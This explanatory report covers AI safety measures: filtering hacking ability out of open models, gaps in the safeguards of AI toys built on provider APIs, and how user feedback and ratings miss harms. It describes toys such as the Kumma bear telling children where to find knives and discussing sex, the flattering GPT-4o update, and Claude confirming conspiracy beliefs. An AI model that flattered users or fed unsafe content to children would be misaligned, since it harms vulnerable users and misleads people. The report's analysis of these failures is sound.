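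AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that Moonshot wanted to avoid releasing open weights that would push the limits of AI hacking ability. The removal made a difference by that standard, because K3.1 Pro scored lower than DeepSeek's model but would have scored higher without it. The aim was still fairly modest, since a limit that depends on what other models can do rises whenever they improve. If every developer followed this rule, open models could still become better at hacking each year.

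### What legitimate users lose and gain

Removing knowledge also affects honest users. A security team that uses K3.1 Pro to look for flaws in its own software gets the weaker version. A company that keeps its model on its own servers can offer restricted knowledge to customers it trusts, but everyone who downloads an open model gets the same weights. The general scores in *Deep Ignorance* suggest that most users would notice little difference, but a vaccine researcher might lose much more. *Deep Ignorance* left virology and medical genomics out of its tests of harmless biology because those subjects overlapped too much with the knowledge targeted for removal.

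Open weights also have large benefits. Independent researchers can examine a model instead of relying on its developer's account of it, and control of the technology is less concentrated. O'Brien and colleagues published their own models so that others could study what filtering does. Moonshot argues that open models help more organisations check their own software, including old systems that rarely get a security review.

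The harm from releasing another open model also depends on what people can already download. When a rival open model solves 85.7% of the same hacking tasks, releasing one that solves 81% gives attackers little new ability. This reasoning doesn't apply to the first open model to reach a given level of ability, and a mistaken release can't be undone. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, the UK's AI Security Institute put open models four to seven months behind the best closed ones and warned that open models' growing hacking ability creates "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse."

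Because open models lag behind closed ones, defenders have a few months to use closed models to find flaws before attackers can use equally capable open ones. The old systems in Moonshot's argument are the least likely to benefit. Their owners would have to run the model, understand its findings and install the repairs, and many have neglected security reviews for years.

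## Apps built by other companies on a provider's model

A company that runs a model, called the model provider, can let other companies build apps on it while keeping the model on its own servers. The provider can then still inspect requests and cut off a customer, which it couldn't do if it published the weights and others ran the model themselves. But the company that makes the app, often called the operator, decides what users see, and many of the safeguards in the provider's own chatbot will be missing unless the operator rebuilds them.

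### How an app reaches the model

An app sends requests to a model through an API (application programming interface), a channel that lets one program use another. With a talking toy, the steps are roughly these:

1. The toy records the child's voice, and software turns the recording into text.
2. The operator's software adds its own instructions, such as "You are a friendly bear talking to a small child", and usually the conversation so far.
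3. The provider's computers run the model and return a reply.
4. The operator's software may check the reply before the toy speaks it.

OpenAI's *Safety best practices*, a guide for developers, gives a sample request that contains the model's name, the user's message, a limit on the length of the reply and a code that identifies the user, but not the user's age. The child also has no ChatGPT account to which OpenAI could apply its teen settings.

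| Safeguard | Does it come with the model? | What the operator has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Trained refusals | Yes, though they can weaken in long conversations | Nothing |
| The provider's checks on requests | Yes, while the app uses that provider | Nothing |
| A separate filter for harmful text | No | Switch it on and act on the results |
| Age checks and teen settings | No | Find out the user's age and set limits |
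| Parental controls and alerts | No | Build them and decide when to alert a parent |
| Break reminders | No | Time each session and interrupt it |
| Crisis notices | Partly, since the model may suggest a hotline in its reply | Detect a crisis and display a suitable local service |
| Report button | No | Build one and read the reports |

The refusals built into a model may not suit an app's users. A general-purpose model has little reason to withhold the fact that people keep knives in a kitchen drawer, because telling an adult this is usually harmless. A company that uses the model in a teddy bear for three-year-olds has to block that answer itself.

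### What providers ask of developers

OpenAI's usage policies require developers to "keep minors safe" and not expose them to age-inappropriate content, but most of the specific measures that would help developers do this are optional. OpenAI offers a free moderation tool that scores text for harmful content, and developers can request the scores along with the model's reply. The scores don't block anything by themselves, so developers have to write software that acts on them. OpenAI also recommends testing the app with hostile inputs and giving users a way to report problems to a human.

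Another optional measure is the safety identifier, a code that stands for one user. The developer makes it by scrambling a username or email address, so OpenAI can link that person's requests without learning who they are. A developer who already sends identifiers with text requests has to supply them separately for each live voice session.

OpenAI's *Safety checks* describes how classifiers sort requests to GPT-5 and later models by risk. If a developer's requests repeatedly reach a high risk level, OpenAI returns an error and sends a warning email. If those requests continue past a deadline, usually seven days, the developer loses access to the model. If the developer has sent identifiers for individual users, OpenAI can block only the user responsible, which gives an app with thousands of customers a good reason to send them.

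This process works better against deliberate misuse than against a badly designed toy. OpenAI currently lists suspicious biological and chemical activity as grounds for blocking a user's identifier. A child whose toy starts describing sex hasn't misused anything, and blocking that child would leave the same fault in every other toy the toymaker has sold.

Providers could also catch unsuitable products earlier, when developers sign up. In March 2026 the US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, reported on what five providers ask at that stage. According to Landymore, in *Children's Toys Are Shipping With Adult AI Inside Them*, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI required only basic information, such as an email address and a credit card number. Only Anthropic asked the group's testers what they planned to build and whether it was for minors.

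PIRG then used three of the platforms to build a chatbot that imitated a teddy bear, taking under 15 minutes on each. *Many AI toys claim to use chatbots meant for adults and teens* identifies the platforms as Google's, OpenAI's and Anthropic's, so Anthropic's question did not stop PIRG. This was only a simulation, and a provider might have noticed a real toy with thousands of users. But PIRG also found at least five toys whose sellers claimed to use Gemini, although Google forbids developers to use its models in products for minors. Some of those claims may be false, since a famous model's name helps to sell a toy.

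### The Kumma teddy bear

PIRG had begun testing AI toys the year before. For *Trouble in Toyland 2025*, Murray, Cross and colleagues (2025) bought four toys, one of which could not stay connected to the internet. The other three were Kumma, a $99 teddy bear from the Singapore-based company FoloToy; Grok, a plush rocket from Curio unrelated to xAI's model; and Miko 3, a small robot on wheels. Kumma ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o by default, though owners could choose another model on a website. Unlike Kumma, Grok and Miko 3 had an age setting, which the researchers set to five for many of the tests.

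The researchers asked the toys about dangerous household objects and about sex, drugs and violence. They raised the mature topics early in some conversations and in longer ones lasting ten minutes to an hour.

Kumma said where knives, pills, matches and plastic bags were likely to be, sometimes while advising the child to ask an adult. The other two toys deflected most of these questions. Early in a conversation, all three usually responded to mature topics by changing the subject or referring the child to an adult, although Kumma tended to give some information first. In longer conversations, Kumma discussed sexual practices in explicit detail and brought up ones the researchers hadn't mentioned.

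OpenAI had acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations, and Kumma's behaviour fits that pattern. But in some of the longer conversations, the researchers also led up to sexual topics gradually and asked about them more persistently, so length was not the only difference. Asking the same question in the first minute of one conversation and the fortieth minute of another would better test the effect of length alone.

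The other toys held up better, probably for different reasons. Grok kept to its limits in long conversations. It may well have used an OpenAI model too, since Curio names OpenAI among the companies that may receive children's data. If so, Curio's own instructions or filters could explain the difference. Miko 3 remembered almost nothing from one question to the next, which made it a duller companion but also meant that a long conversation could do little to weaken its limits.

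Murray and colleagues give examples rather than rates, and they accept that a child is unlikely to ask about sex in the way their researchers did. The results are good evidence that Kumma's limits could fail completely, but they can't be used to estimate how often a child would hear such things.

The owner's choice of model also mattered. OECD's *AI Teddy Bear Toy Pulled After Giving Harmful Instructions to Children* (2025) links the bear's advice on lighting matches to GPT-4o. Kumma was running Mistral Large, from the French company Mistral, when it gave the step-by-step instructions that Murray and colleagues quote. An owner who switched models on the website also changed which requests the bear's model had been trained to refuse, probably without realising it.

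### Suspension and return

Within about a week of PIRG's report, OpenAI suspended FoloToy for violating its policies, according to OPB's *Consumer and child advocacy groups warn against AI toys* (2025). FoloToy stopped selling the bear and announced a safety audit of its model, content filters and data handling.

OpenAI says it runs classifiers to help prevent people from using its services to harm minors. In Kumma's case, the suspension came only after outsiders had bought the toy, talked to it and published the results. A classifier that checks only the text may fail to flag a case like this, because an explanation of a sexual practice can be acceptable in an app for adults, and the text alone may not show that the request came from a teddy bear.

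Kumma lost access to OpenAI but was back on sale by mid-December. AFP reported that, according to FoloToy's website, the bear now used a chatbot from Coze, a platform owned by the Chinese company ByteDance. *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids* reports that PIRG retested the bear and found that it no longer explained how to light matches or discussed sexual kinks. The retest can't separate the effect of the new model from that of any new filters.

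It is unclear whether FoloToy stopped using OpenAI's models. In March 2026 it was still advertising access to GPT-5.1, while OpenAI told PIRG that FoloToy's access remained revoked. Landymore suggests that FoloToy may have advertised falsely or opened a new account under another name. Opening a new account would be easy if signing up takes only an email address and a credit card.

### Tests of other toys in 2026

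Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (January 2026) found that 27% of outputs from Grem, Bondu and Miko 3, three toys designed for children, were inappropriate for them.

PIRG tested seven toys for its next annual report, in November 2026. Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026) reports that Kumma now cut off inappropriate conversations, even long ones. GoLabs' AI Panda and Alilo's Smart AI Bunny did much worse. Both talked explicitly about sex and helped researchers look for hazards around the home, and their filters weakened as conversations went on. The panda gave a ten-point list of places to look for knives.

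Alilo's bunny had failed PIRG's tests in 2025 as well, and that December the company said it was carrying out a "rigorous and detailed" review. Bad publicity was therefore not enough to fix every toy. FoloToy had also lost its model provider and temporarily stopped its own sales, which may have given it a stronger reason to improve, but two companies are too few to establish that.

Shops also acted as a safeguard. After the 2026 report, Amazon, Walmart and Macy's removed the products that PIRG had flagged, according to Belsky (2026), in *AI toys marketed to kids can veer into explicit conversations*. The removals protect later buyers from those toys but not from toys that nobody has tested, and campaigners counted more than 50 AI toys on Amazon's US site that month.

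### Reminders and alerts missing from Miko 3 and Bondu

A toy can keep to suitable topics and still lack safeguards that ChatGPT has. Miko advertised screen-time limits to parents who paid $14.99 a month for a subscription. Murray and colleagues bought the subscription and set a daily limit of 30 minutes, with a break reminder every 15. The robot kept going after 30 minutes and never gave a reminder.

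The settings applied only to a children's section of Miko's phone app. A notice beside the control explained this, but a parent who overlooked it would have believed the robot had a limit. The weekly usage report could have strengthened that belief, because it showed 19 minutes of use for a week when the researchers had used the robot for more than an hour.

The researchers could not establish which model the Miko 3 robot used. Even if every reply had come from an OpenAI model, the robot would have lacked ChatGPT's break reminders, because they are part of OpenAI's app.

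None of the three toys could alert a parent to a worrying conversation, although OpenAI had introduced such alerts for linked ChatGPT accounts two months earlier. Education Week's *'Dangerous, Manipulative Tendencies'* (2026) describes a similar gap in Bondu, which told a tester where to find unsafe objects and chemicals at home. The toy said to ask a grown-up first but did not flag the exchange as a possible sign of self-harm. In the same tests, Miko 3 answered "Your roof or a window" when asked for a good place to jump from.

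Most small children who ask where to find bleach are probably just curious. An alert for every such question would produce many false alarms, and parents would learn to ignore the alerts. The case for an alert is stronger when a child asks about jumping from a height, since a parent would want to know whether the child was distressed or playing. The missing alerts also matter less if they would have worked poorly, and ChatGPT's own alerts failed to reach parents in tests with newly linked accounts.

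### Who knows about the child

The operator of an AI toy knows that most of its users are children, and may also have the child's age and a way to contact the parent. The model provider receives the messages, and a user identifier if the operator sends one. It might recognise distress in a message, but it can't contact a parent. Without identifiers, it also can't easily tell whether worrying messages in ten conversations came from ten children or one.

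The toys PIRG tested in 2025 varied widely in what parents could see. Curio gave parents full transcripts as the conversation happened, though even these protect a child only if a parent reads them. Miko gave parents a summary of activities. FoloToy claimed that its dashboard let parents monitor the child's experience, but the researchers found that it gave no information about how the child used the bear.

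A family that has a bad experience with an AI toy will probably complain to the toy company or the shop, because buyers often can't tell whose model is inside. Fairplay's *100 experts and organizations urge transparency from AI toy companies* (2026) objects that toy makers and AI companies give buyers little information about how the products work. The model provider may learn of the problem only if the toy company passes the complaint on. The toy company has a reason not to, because it could lose access to the model.

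### How California divides the duties

California's law on companion chatbots, SB 243, places its duties on the operator, which the current text, as given in GovBuddy's *SB 867* (2026), defines as anyone who offers people in California a platform for companion chatbots. The operator of a companion app is normally the company behind it. A provider that only sells model access to other businesses probably falls outside the definition, although the wording leaves some room for argument.

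The law's extra duties towards minors, including the reminders every three hours, apply when the operator knows that the user is a minor. It makes sense to put these duties on the company most likely to know. But the knowledge requirement also gives the operator of a general companion app a reason not to ask about age, though a toy maker would find it much harder to claim it didn't know that its users were minors.

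The term "provider" in the EU AI Act can be confusing here because a company that puts an AI system on the market under its own name is the provider of that system, even if another company trained the model. The main duties for a finished talking toy would therefore usually fall on the toy company.

For toys, California has stopped relying on operators. SB 867, which the governor signed on 10 September 2026, bans the manufacture and sale of toys with companion chatbots until 1 January 2031. It covers products that companies design, market or manufacture for play by children under 16. This wording may cover toys that campaigners found on Amazon, where many listings promoted toys for children as young as three but gave an age setting of 16 to 18. The California State Senate says the ban is meant to give lawmakers time to update the rules before these toys become widespread.

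The ban doesn't depend on parents changing a setting or toy makers using a filter, though the state still has to enforce it against online sellers. Its drawback is that it doesn't distinguish between good and bad toys, so it would apply to a bear that ends inappropriate conversations as well as a bunny that continues them.

### Whether to leave safety to the app maker

Operators know their users best, which is a good argument for giving them most of the responsibility. A sex education service needs to discuss subjects that a toy should avoid, so a single filter for all of a provider's customers would be too strict for the service or too loose for the toy. OpenAI's general moderation tool would probably not flag a sentence about where people keep knives, but a toy company can block that subject. It can also go further and limit the toy to answers its staff have checked, an approach OpenAI's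 guide suggests for some apps.

Knowing who the users are only helps if the company acts on it. FoloToy knew it was making a toy, yet it released a teddy bear that had no age setting and would talk about sex for up to an hour. When PIRG asked OpenAI about toys, the company mentioned the tools it gives developers for detecting harmful content, but Murray and colleagues could not tell whether toy makers had to use those tools, or whether they did. Nobody has published the share of apps that use OpenAI's moderation tool.

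An operator that leaves out a filter removes it for every customer, whereas a parent who leaves a control off affects one family. But an operator has to install the filter only once, and it then keeps checking replies without further effort from anyone. The danger is that the companies most likely to skip an optional filter are those that were careless about the rest of the product.

R.J. Cross, who led PIRG's research, told Landymore that an AI company should at least want a list of everyone who plans to make a product for children. With that list, a provider could require a filter for those products and test some of them itself, and operators could still add stricter limits. Some developers would lie to stay off the list, but a toy company has to advertise to families to sell anything, so a provider could look for these products among toys for sale online, which is how PIRG found its examples.

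## User reports and ratings as a source of safety information

Companies use chatbot users' problem reports and thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings to find failures their own tests missed, to train models, and to decide whether to release them. In reinforcement learning, a common stage of training, a model writes answers to a prompt, software scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. The software can base its scores partly on users' past ratings. Before a release, a company can give the new model to a small group of users and compare their ratings with those from users of the old one.

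### Why fewer reports need not mean less harm

The number of reports depends both on how much harm occurs and on how much of it people report. The figures in this table are invented:

| Case | Harms | Share reported | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1,000 | 6% | 60 |
| People report less | 1,000 | 3% | 30 |
| Harm doubles and people report less | 2,000 | 3% | 60 |

A company that saw reports fall from 60 to 30 might conclude that its product had become twice as safe, when only users' willingness to report had changed. In the last case, harm has doubled, but the company sees no change in reports.

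Reports can be even more misleading when people report some harms more often than others. Suppose 500 of the 1,000 harms are obvious and people report 10% of them, while the other 500 are hard to notice and people report 2%. The company again gets 60 reports. If it then halves the obvious harms while the hard-to-notice ones double, reports fall by a quarter, to 45, but total harm rises by a quarter, to 1,250.

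A low reporting rate matters less when the company only needs to learn that a fault exists. If 50 people run into the same fault and each has a 6% chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report is about 95%. At 3%, it is still about 78%. But if nobody recognises the fault, there will be no reports however many people it affects.

### Unreported side effects of medicines

Medicines regulators have relied on voluntary reports of side effects for decades, and researchers have measured how many side effects those reports miss. One method is to compare the reports with active surveillance, in which researchers look for side effects among patients. In *Underreporting and Triggering Factors for Reporting ADRs of Two Ophthalmic Drugs*, Contreras-Salinas, Baiza-Durán and colleagues (2022) made this comparison for two eye medicines, using the number of side effects per 10,000 daily doses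 in each source.

A 2006 review by Hazell and Shakir estimated that 94% of side effects went unreported, according to *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings*. The 6% reporting rate in the invented example matches that figure, but real rates vary widely. In a Canadian study of a life-threatening skin reaction, only 4% of 674 cases over six years reached the national reporting programme. At one Australian centre, reports were filed for 71.6% of 81 patients with severe skin reactions. Severity alone therefore doesn't ensure that doctors report a case.

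Some side effects go unreported because nobody recognises them. *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions in Finland* describes a survey of health professionals in which 55 respondents had never reported a side effect. Of these, 43 (78%) said they would have reported one if they had recognised it. They may have been making excuses, but reminders to report can't help people who don't recognise side effects.

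Voluntary reports are still valuable because they can reveal rare and unexpected drug reactions that clinical trials miss. *Barriers to Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting Among Physicians, Nurses, and Pharmacists* argues that automated analysis of health records doesn't replace them, because many warnings begin when a clinician decides that an event might be important. Chatbot users are in a weaker position than patients because they usually have no trained professional watching for harm.

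### How rarely chatbot users give feedback

Chatbot users seldom use the rating buttons. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) examined nine weeks of use by 372 users of a coding chatbot. They rated about 200 of roughly 36,000 exchanges (0.6%), and these ratings appeared in about 2% of their conversations. Most of the unrated exchanges probably contained nothing to report, so the 0.6% isn't comparable to the 6% for side effects. To calculate a reporting rate, researchers would need an independent count of the bad answers.

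Users also give feedback in their messages. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) found positive feedback in only 1.25% of users' messages, since satisfied users often end the conversation instead. Complaints are more common. A company can search for them without asking users to press a button, and in the coding study this method could cover about 67% of conversations.

Users complain only if they notice a problem and dislike it. According to *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025), messages that led to positive feedback were slightly more toxic than other messages. That could happen if people who ask for offensive material are pleased to get it.

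Users may also not think to report serious problems with the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. In tests described in *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (2026), people readily used the buttons for unhelpful or irrelevant answers. When an answer was potentially harmful, some first looked elsewhere, such as for a reporting option in a menu, and some wanted to tell the chatbot itself. Adding a flag next to the buttons confused some people, who couldn't see how it differed from a thumbs-down. A company that counts only thumbs-down ratings could therefore miss a larger share of serious complaints than of trivial ones.

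### The flattering GPT-4o update

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that made it excessively eager to please, which researchers call sycophancy. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how user ratings contributed both to training the update and to the decision to release it.

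In training the update, OpenAI had added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes that this, combined with changes involving the model's memory of past conversations and fresher data, weakened the main score, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It also believes that user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses". OpenAI called this an early assessment, and its account includes no test of the update without the ratings, so it isn't clear how much of the sycophancy they caused.

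Before the release, the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it, and OpenAI's automated tests of behaviour generally looked good. None of the tests it used to decide on releases specifically tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI weighed their impressions against the favourable results and released the update, which it later said was the wrong decision.

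User feedback also helped OpenAI discover the mistake. The release finished on Friday 25 April, and the company monitored early use and other signals, including feedback, over the next two days. Late on Sunday it changed the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the earlier version. The process took about 24 hours.

OpenAI doesn't say whether the feedback that alerted it came from ratings or from written complaints. The difference matters because someone can give one flattering answer a thumbs-up, then complain after 20 more that the model flatters everything.

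OpenAI has since committed to blocking releases over problems such as sycophancy even when ratings look good. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction much more weight. That should help with flattery that people grow tired of, but it would do less for someone who comes to believe something false and is still happy with the chatbot a year later.

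### Harms that users enjoy or don't notice

In *Who's in Charge?*, published in January 2026, Sharma, McCain and colleagues compared users' ratings with a separate assessment of the same conversations. They looked for conversations in which Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, could undermine people's judgement. In some, Claude confirmed users' beliefs that they were victims of a conspiracy. In others, it declared a user's partner toxic or wrote romantic messages that the user seemed to send word for word.

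The team, which included Anthropic researchers, used AI models to classify 1.5 million conversations from a week in December 2025. The most common severe problem was the potential to distort someone's beliefs about reality, which appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 of these daily.

Sharma, McCain and colleagues then examined ratings in a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025:

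| What the classifier found | Share of thumbs-up ratings |
|---|---|
| Moderate or severe potential to distort beliefs, moral judgements or actions | Above average |
| Signs that the user had adopted a false belief | Above average |
| Signs that the user had adopted a moral judgement at odds with their own values | Well below average |
| Signs that the user had acted against their own values | Well below average |

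People therefore seem to mark down conversations they regret, but not those that mislead them without their noticing. This makes sense, because someone who has come to believe in a conspiracy has no reason to criticise a chatbot for agreeing. Potentially harmful conversations got higher ratings in every subject area the team examined, so the difference isn't simply due to people rating personal conversations more generously than technical ones.

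The low ratings in the last two rows are less informative than they look. The classifier often identified those cases by users' expressions of regret, so unhappy users were more likely to be included. The ratings also covered whole conversations, and people might have liked a more careful answer just as much. A conversation that could distort someone's judgement may also do no harm. For example, some users who enjoyed blunt advice about a partner may have received good advice.

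A user who sends a message written by Claude and regrets it the following week may never return to the conversation, so the rating may not reflect the regret. In other cases, the harm falls on somebody else. A person who gets the deepfake they asked for may well give it a thumbs-up, while the person it depicts has no way to rate it.

### Volunteer decline on Community Notes

Feedback is also useful only as long as people keep giving it. Community Notes, the fact-checking system on the social network X, has unusually good public records of how participation changes over the years. Volunteers write short corrections to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate them. X shows a note to everyone only if people who usually disagree rate it as helpful. Writing a correction takes far more effort than pressing thumbs-down, so participation in chatbot ratings may not change in the same way.

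The number of people who wrote at least one note a month grew as X opened the system to more countries, and it levelled off at about 40,000 in the second half of 2024. Indicator, a news site that covers online deception, reported in October 2025 that the number had mostly fallen that year. Arjmandi-Lari, Mantzarlis and Stafford (2025), in *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X*, found that new volunteers were also less likely to stay:

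| When people wrote their first note | Still writing a year later |
|---|---|
| First half of 2023 | 46% |
| Second half of 2023 | 40% |
| First half of 2024 | 34% |
| Second half of 2024 | 31% |

Other measures look steadier. De la Fuente, Doctor and Hohlfeld (2025), in *The trust-consensus paradox*, found that the numbers of ratings and active raters had stayed roughly flat for two years. R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* counted about 54,000 to 70,000 human-written notes a month from September 2025 to March 2026. There is good evidence that X was keeping fewer of its new writers, but no good evidence that volunteer work as a whole was collapsing.

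Retention may have fallen because later volunteers were less committed from the start, rather than because people now tire of the work sooner. X was still opening the system to new countries in 2023 and 2024, so the later volunteers were a different group.

Writers may also give up because X publishes only about 10% of notes. Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues tested this by comparing people whose first note scored just above the threshold for publication with people whose first note scored just below it. The two groups should otherwise be similar. The first version of the study, in 2025, found that publication made people 5% more likely to write again. With data up to June 2026, the estimated increase was 9.6 percentage points, but the 95% interval ran from a decrease of 3.3 points to an increase of 23.5, so there may be no effect. When a fault briefly hid all notes in May 2025, the number of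 contributors fell to 57% of its usual level, but many people kept writing notes.

Some users may have switched to Grok, the chatbot that X built into the site in March 2025. Asking Grok whether a post is true takes seconds. In a working paper described by Indicator, Zhou and Hou used data from the three months before Grok was added to project participation without it. Over the next three months, the numbers of contributors, notes, ratings and requests for notes all fell below the projection. In a comment to Meta's Oversight Board, IDZ (2025) also attributes the fall in participation to chatbots. That is plausible, but anything else that changed in those months could have caused the same gap. Renault, Mosleh and Rand also found a substantial drop in proposed notes but said that their paper did not show that Grok had caused it.

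AI note writers can't have caused the fall in early 2025, because X didn't admit the first one until September that year. X's own AI writer has since produced much of what users see, with 52% of the notes displayed in June 2026 (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026, *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*) and 55% by September (DiResta, 2026, *Briefing*).

Miller and colleagues, who work on Community Notes at X's parent company, argue that AI notes add to human ones instead of replacing them. They point out that 42% of posts with a displayed note have only AI notes. But volunteers may have written nothing on those posts because an AI note was already there. X's AI writer was first on 60% of the posts where another writer also proposed a note. R Street found that the number of human notes held steady, which is better evidence that AI wasn't displacing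 volunteers, but its data end in March 2026, when AI wrote only 12.7% of notes.

Notes written by AI still need volunteers, because humans have to rate them. DiResta reports that 88% of notes lack enough ratings for a decision, a share that has been fairly stable for three years. More notes can worsen this shortage, although Miller and colleagues found that X's AI writer produced 52% of displayed notes while using only 22% of all ratings.

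### Sources that need no volunteers

Automated analysis can find harmful conversations that users liked. In the Anthropic study, a small AI model discarded clearly irrelevant conversations, and a larger one rated the rest for severity. Software then grouped summaries of similar conversations, so the researchers could study patterns without reading people's chats.

A company could also use this method to estimate how much harm its users fail to report, as researchers do for medicines. If the analysis found 1,000 harmful conversations and users had reported 60 of them, the reporting rate would be 6%. The company could then check whether a fall in reports came from less harm or less reporting.

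The estimate would be rough. The small model in the Anthropic study missed about a tenth of the conversations with moderate or severe problems or risk factors. The larger model came within one severity level of human raters more than 95% of the time, but on a four-level scale it could still mistake a moderate case for a severe one. Severe cases were so rare in the study that if a classifier wrongly flagged one harmless conversation in 1,000 as severe, its false alarms would outnumber the real cases.

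Automated analysis also intrudes on users' privacy, because software reads conversations about subjects such as abuse and suicidal thoughts. Keeping conversations only briefly limits the intrusion but makes long-term trends harder to study. Anthropic's ordinary conversations weren't available for long enough, so the team used rated conversations, which the company keeps for longer. Among those, potentially harmful conversations became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. This evidence still depended on users who volunteered feedback, and the team couldn't tell how much of the increase came from changes in who those users were.

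Some harms leave no trace that an AI company can analyse. The company can't see conversations with a model that someone has downloaded, and a single conversation seldom shows what the user did afterwards.

Outside auditors can avoid intruding on real users' privacy by testing with invented users, as the tests of AI toys and ChatGPT's teen settings did. They can also recognise a bad answer that a user would enjoy. But they find only the failures they think to look for, and their results don't show how often real users encounter those failures. Measuring that would require many real conversations. If one conversation in 1,300 has a severe problem, a random sample of 10,000 would contain only about eight.

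Governments can require companies to report serious incidents instead of relying on users' goodwill, but a company can report only what it knows about. Ford learned of one fatal BlueCruise crash from an online forum. A company that searches harder for incidents will also report more of them and may appear more dangerous than its rivals, which gives it a reason not to search. Regulators could reduce this problem by setting a minimum standard for how companies search.

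Incident reports create privacy problems, since an account of a conversation about suicide may identify the person even without a name. Removing the details protects that person but can leave outsiders unable to work out what went wrong. If incidents are defined to include only deaths and injuries, reports would also miss most cases in which a chatbot persuaded a satisfied user of something false.
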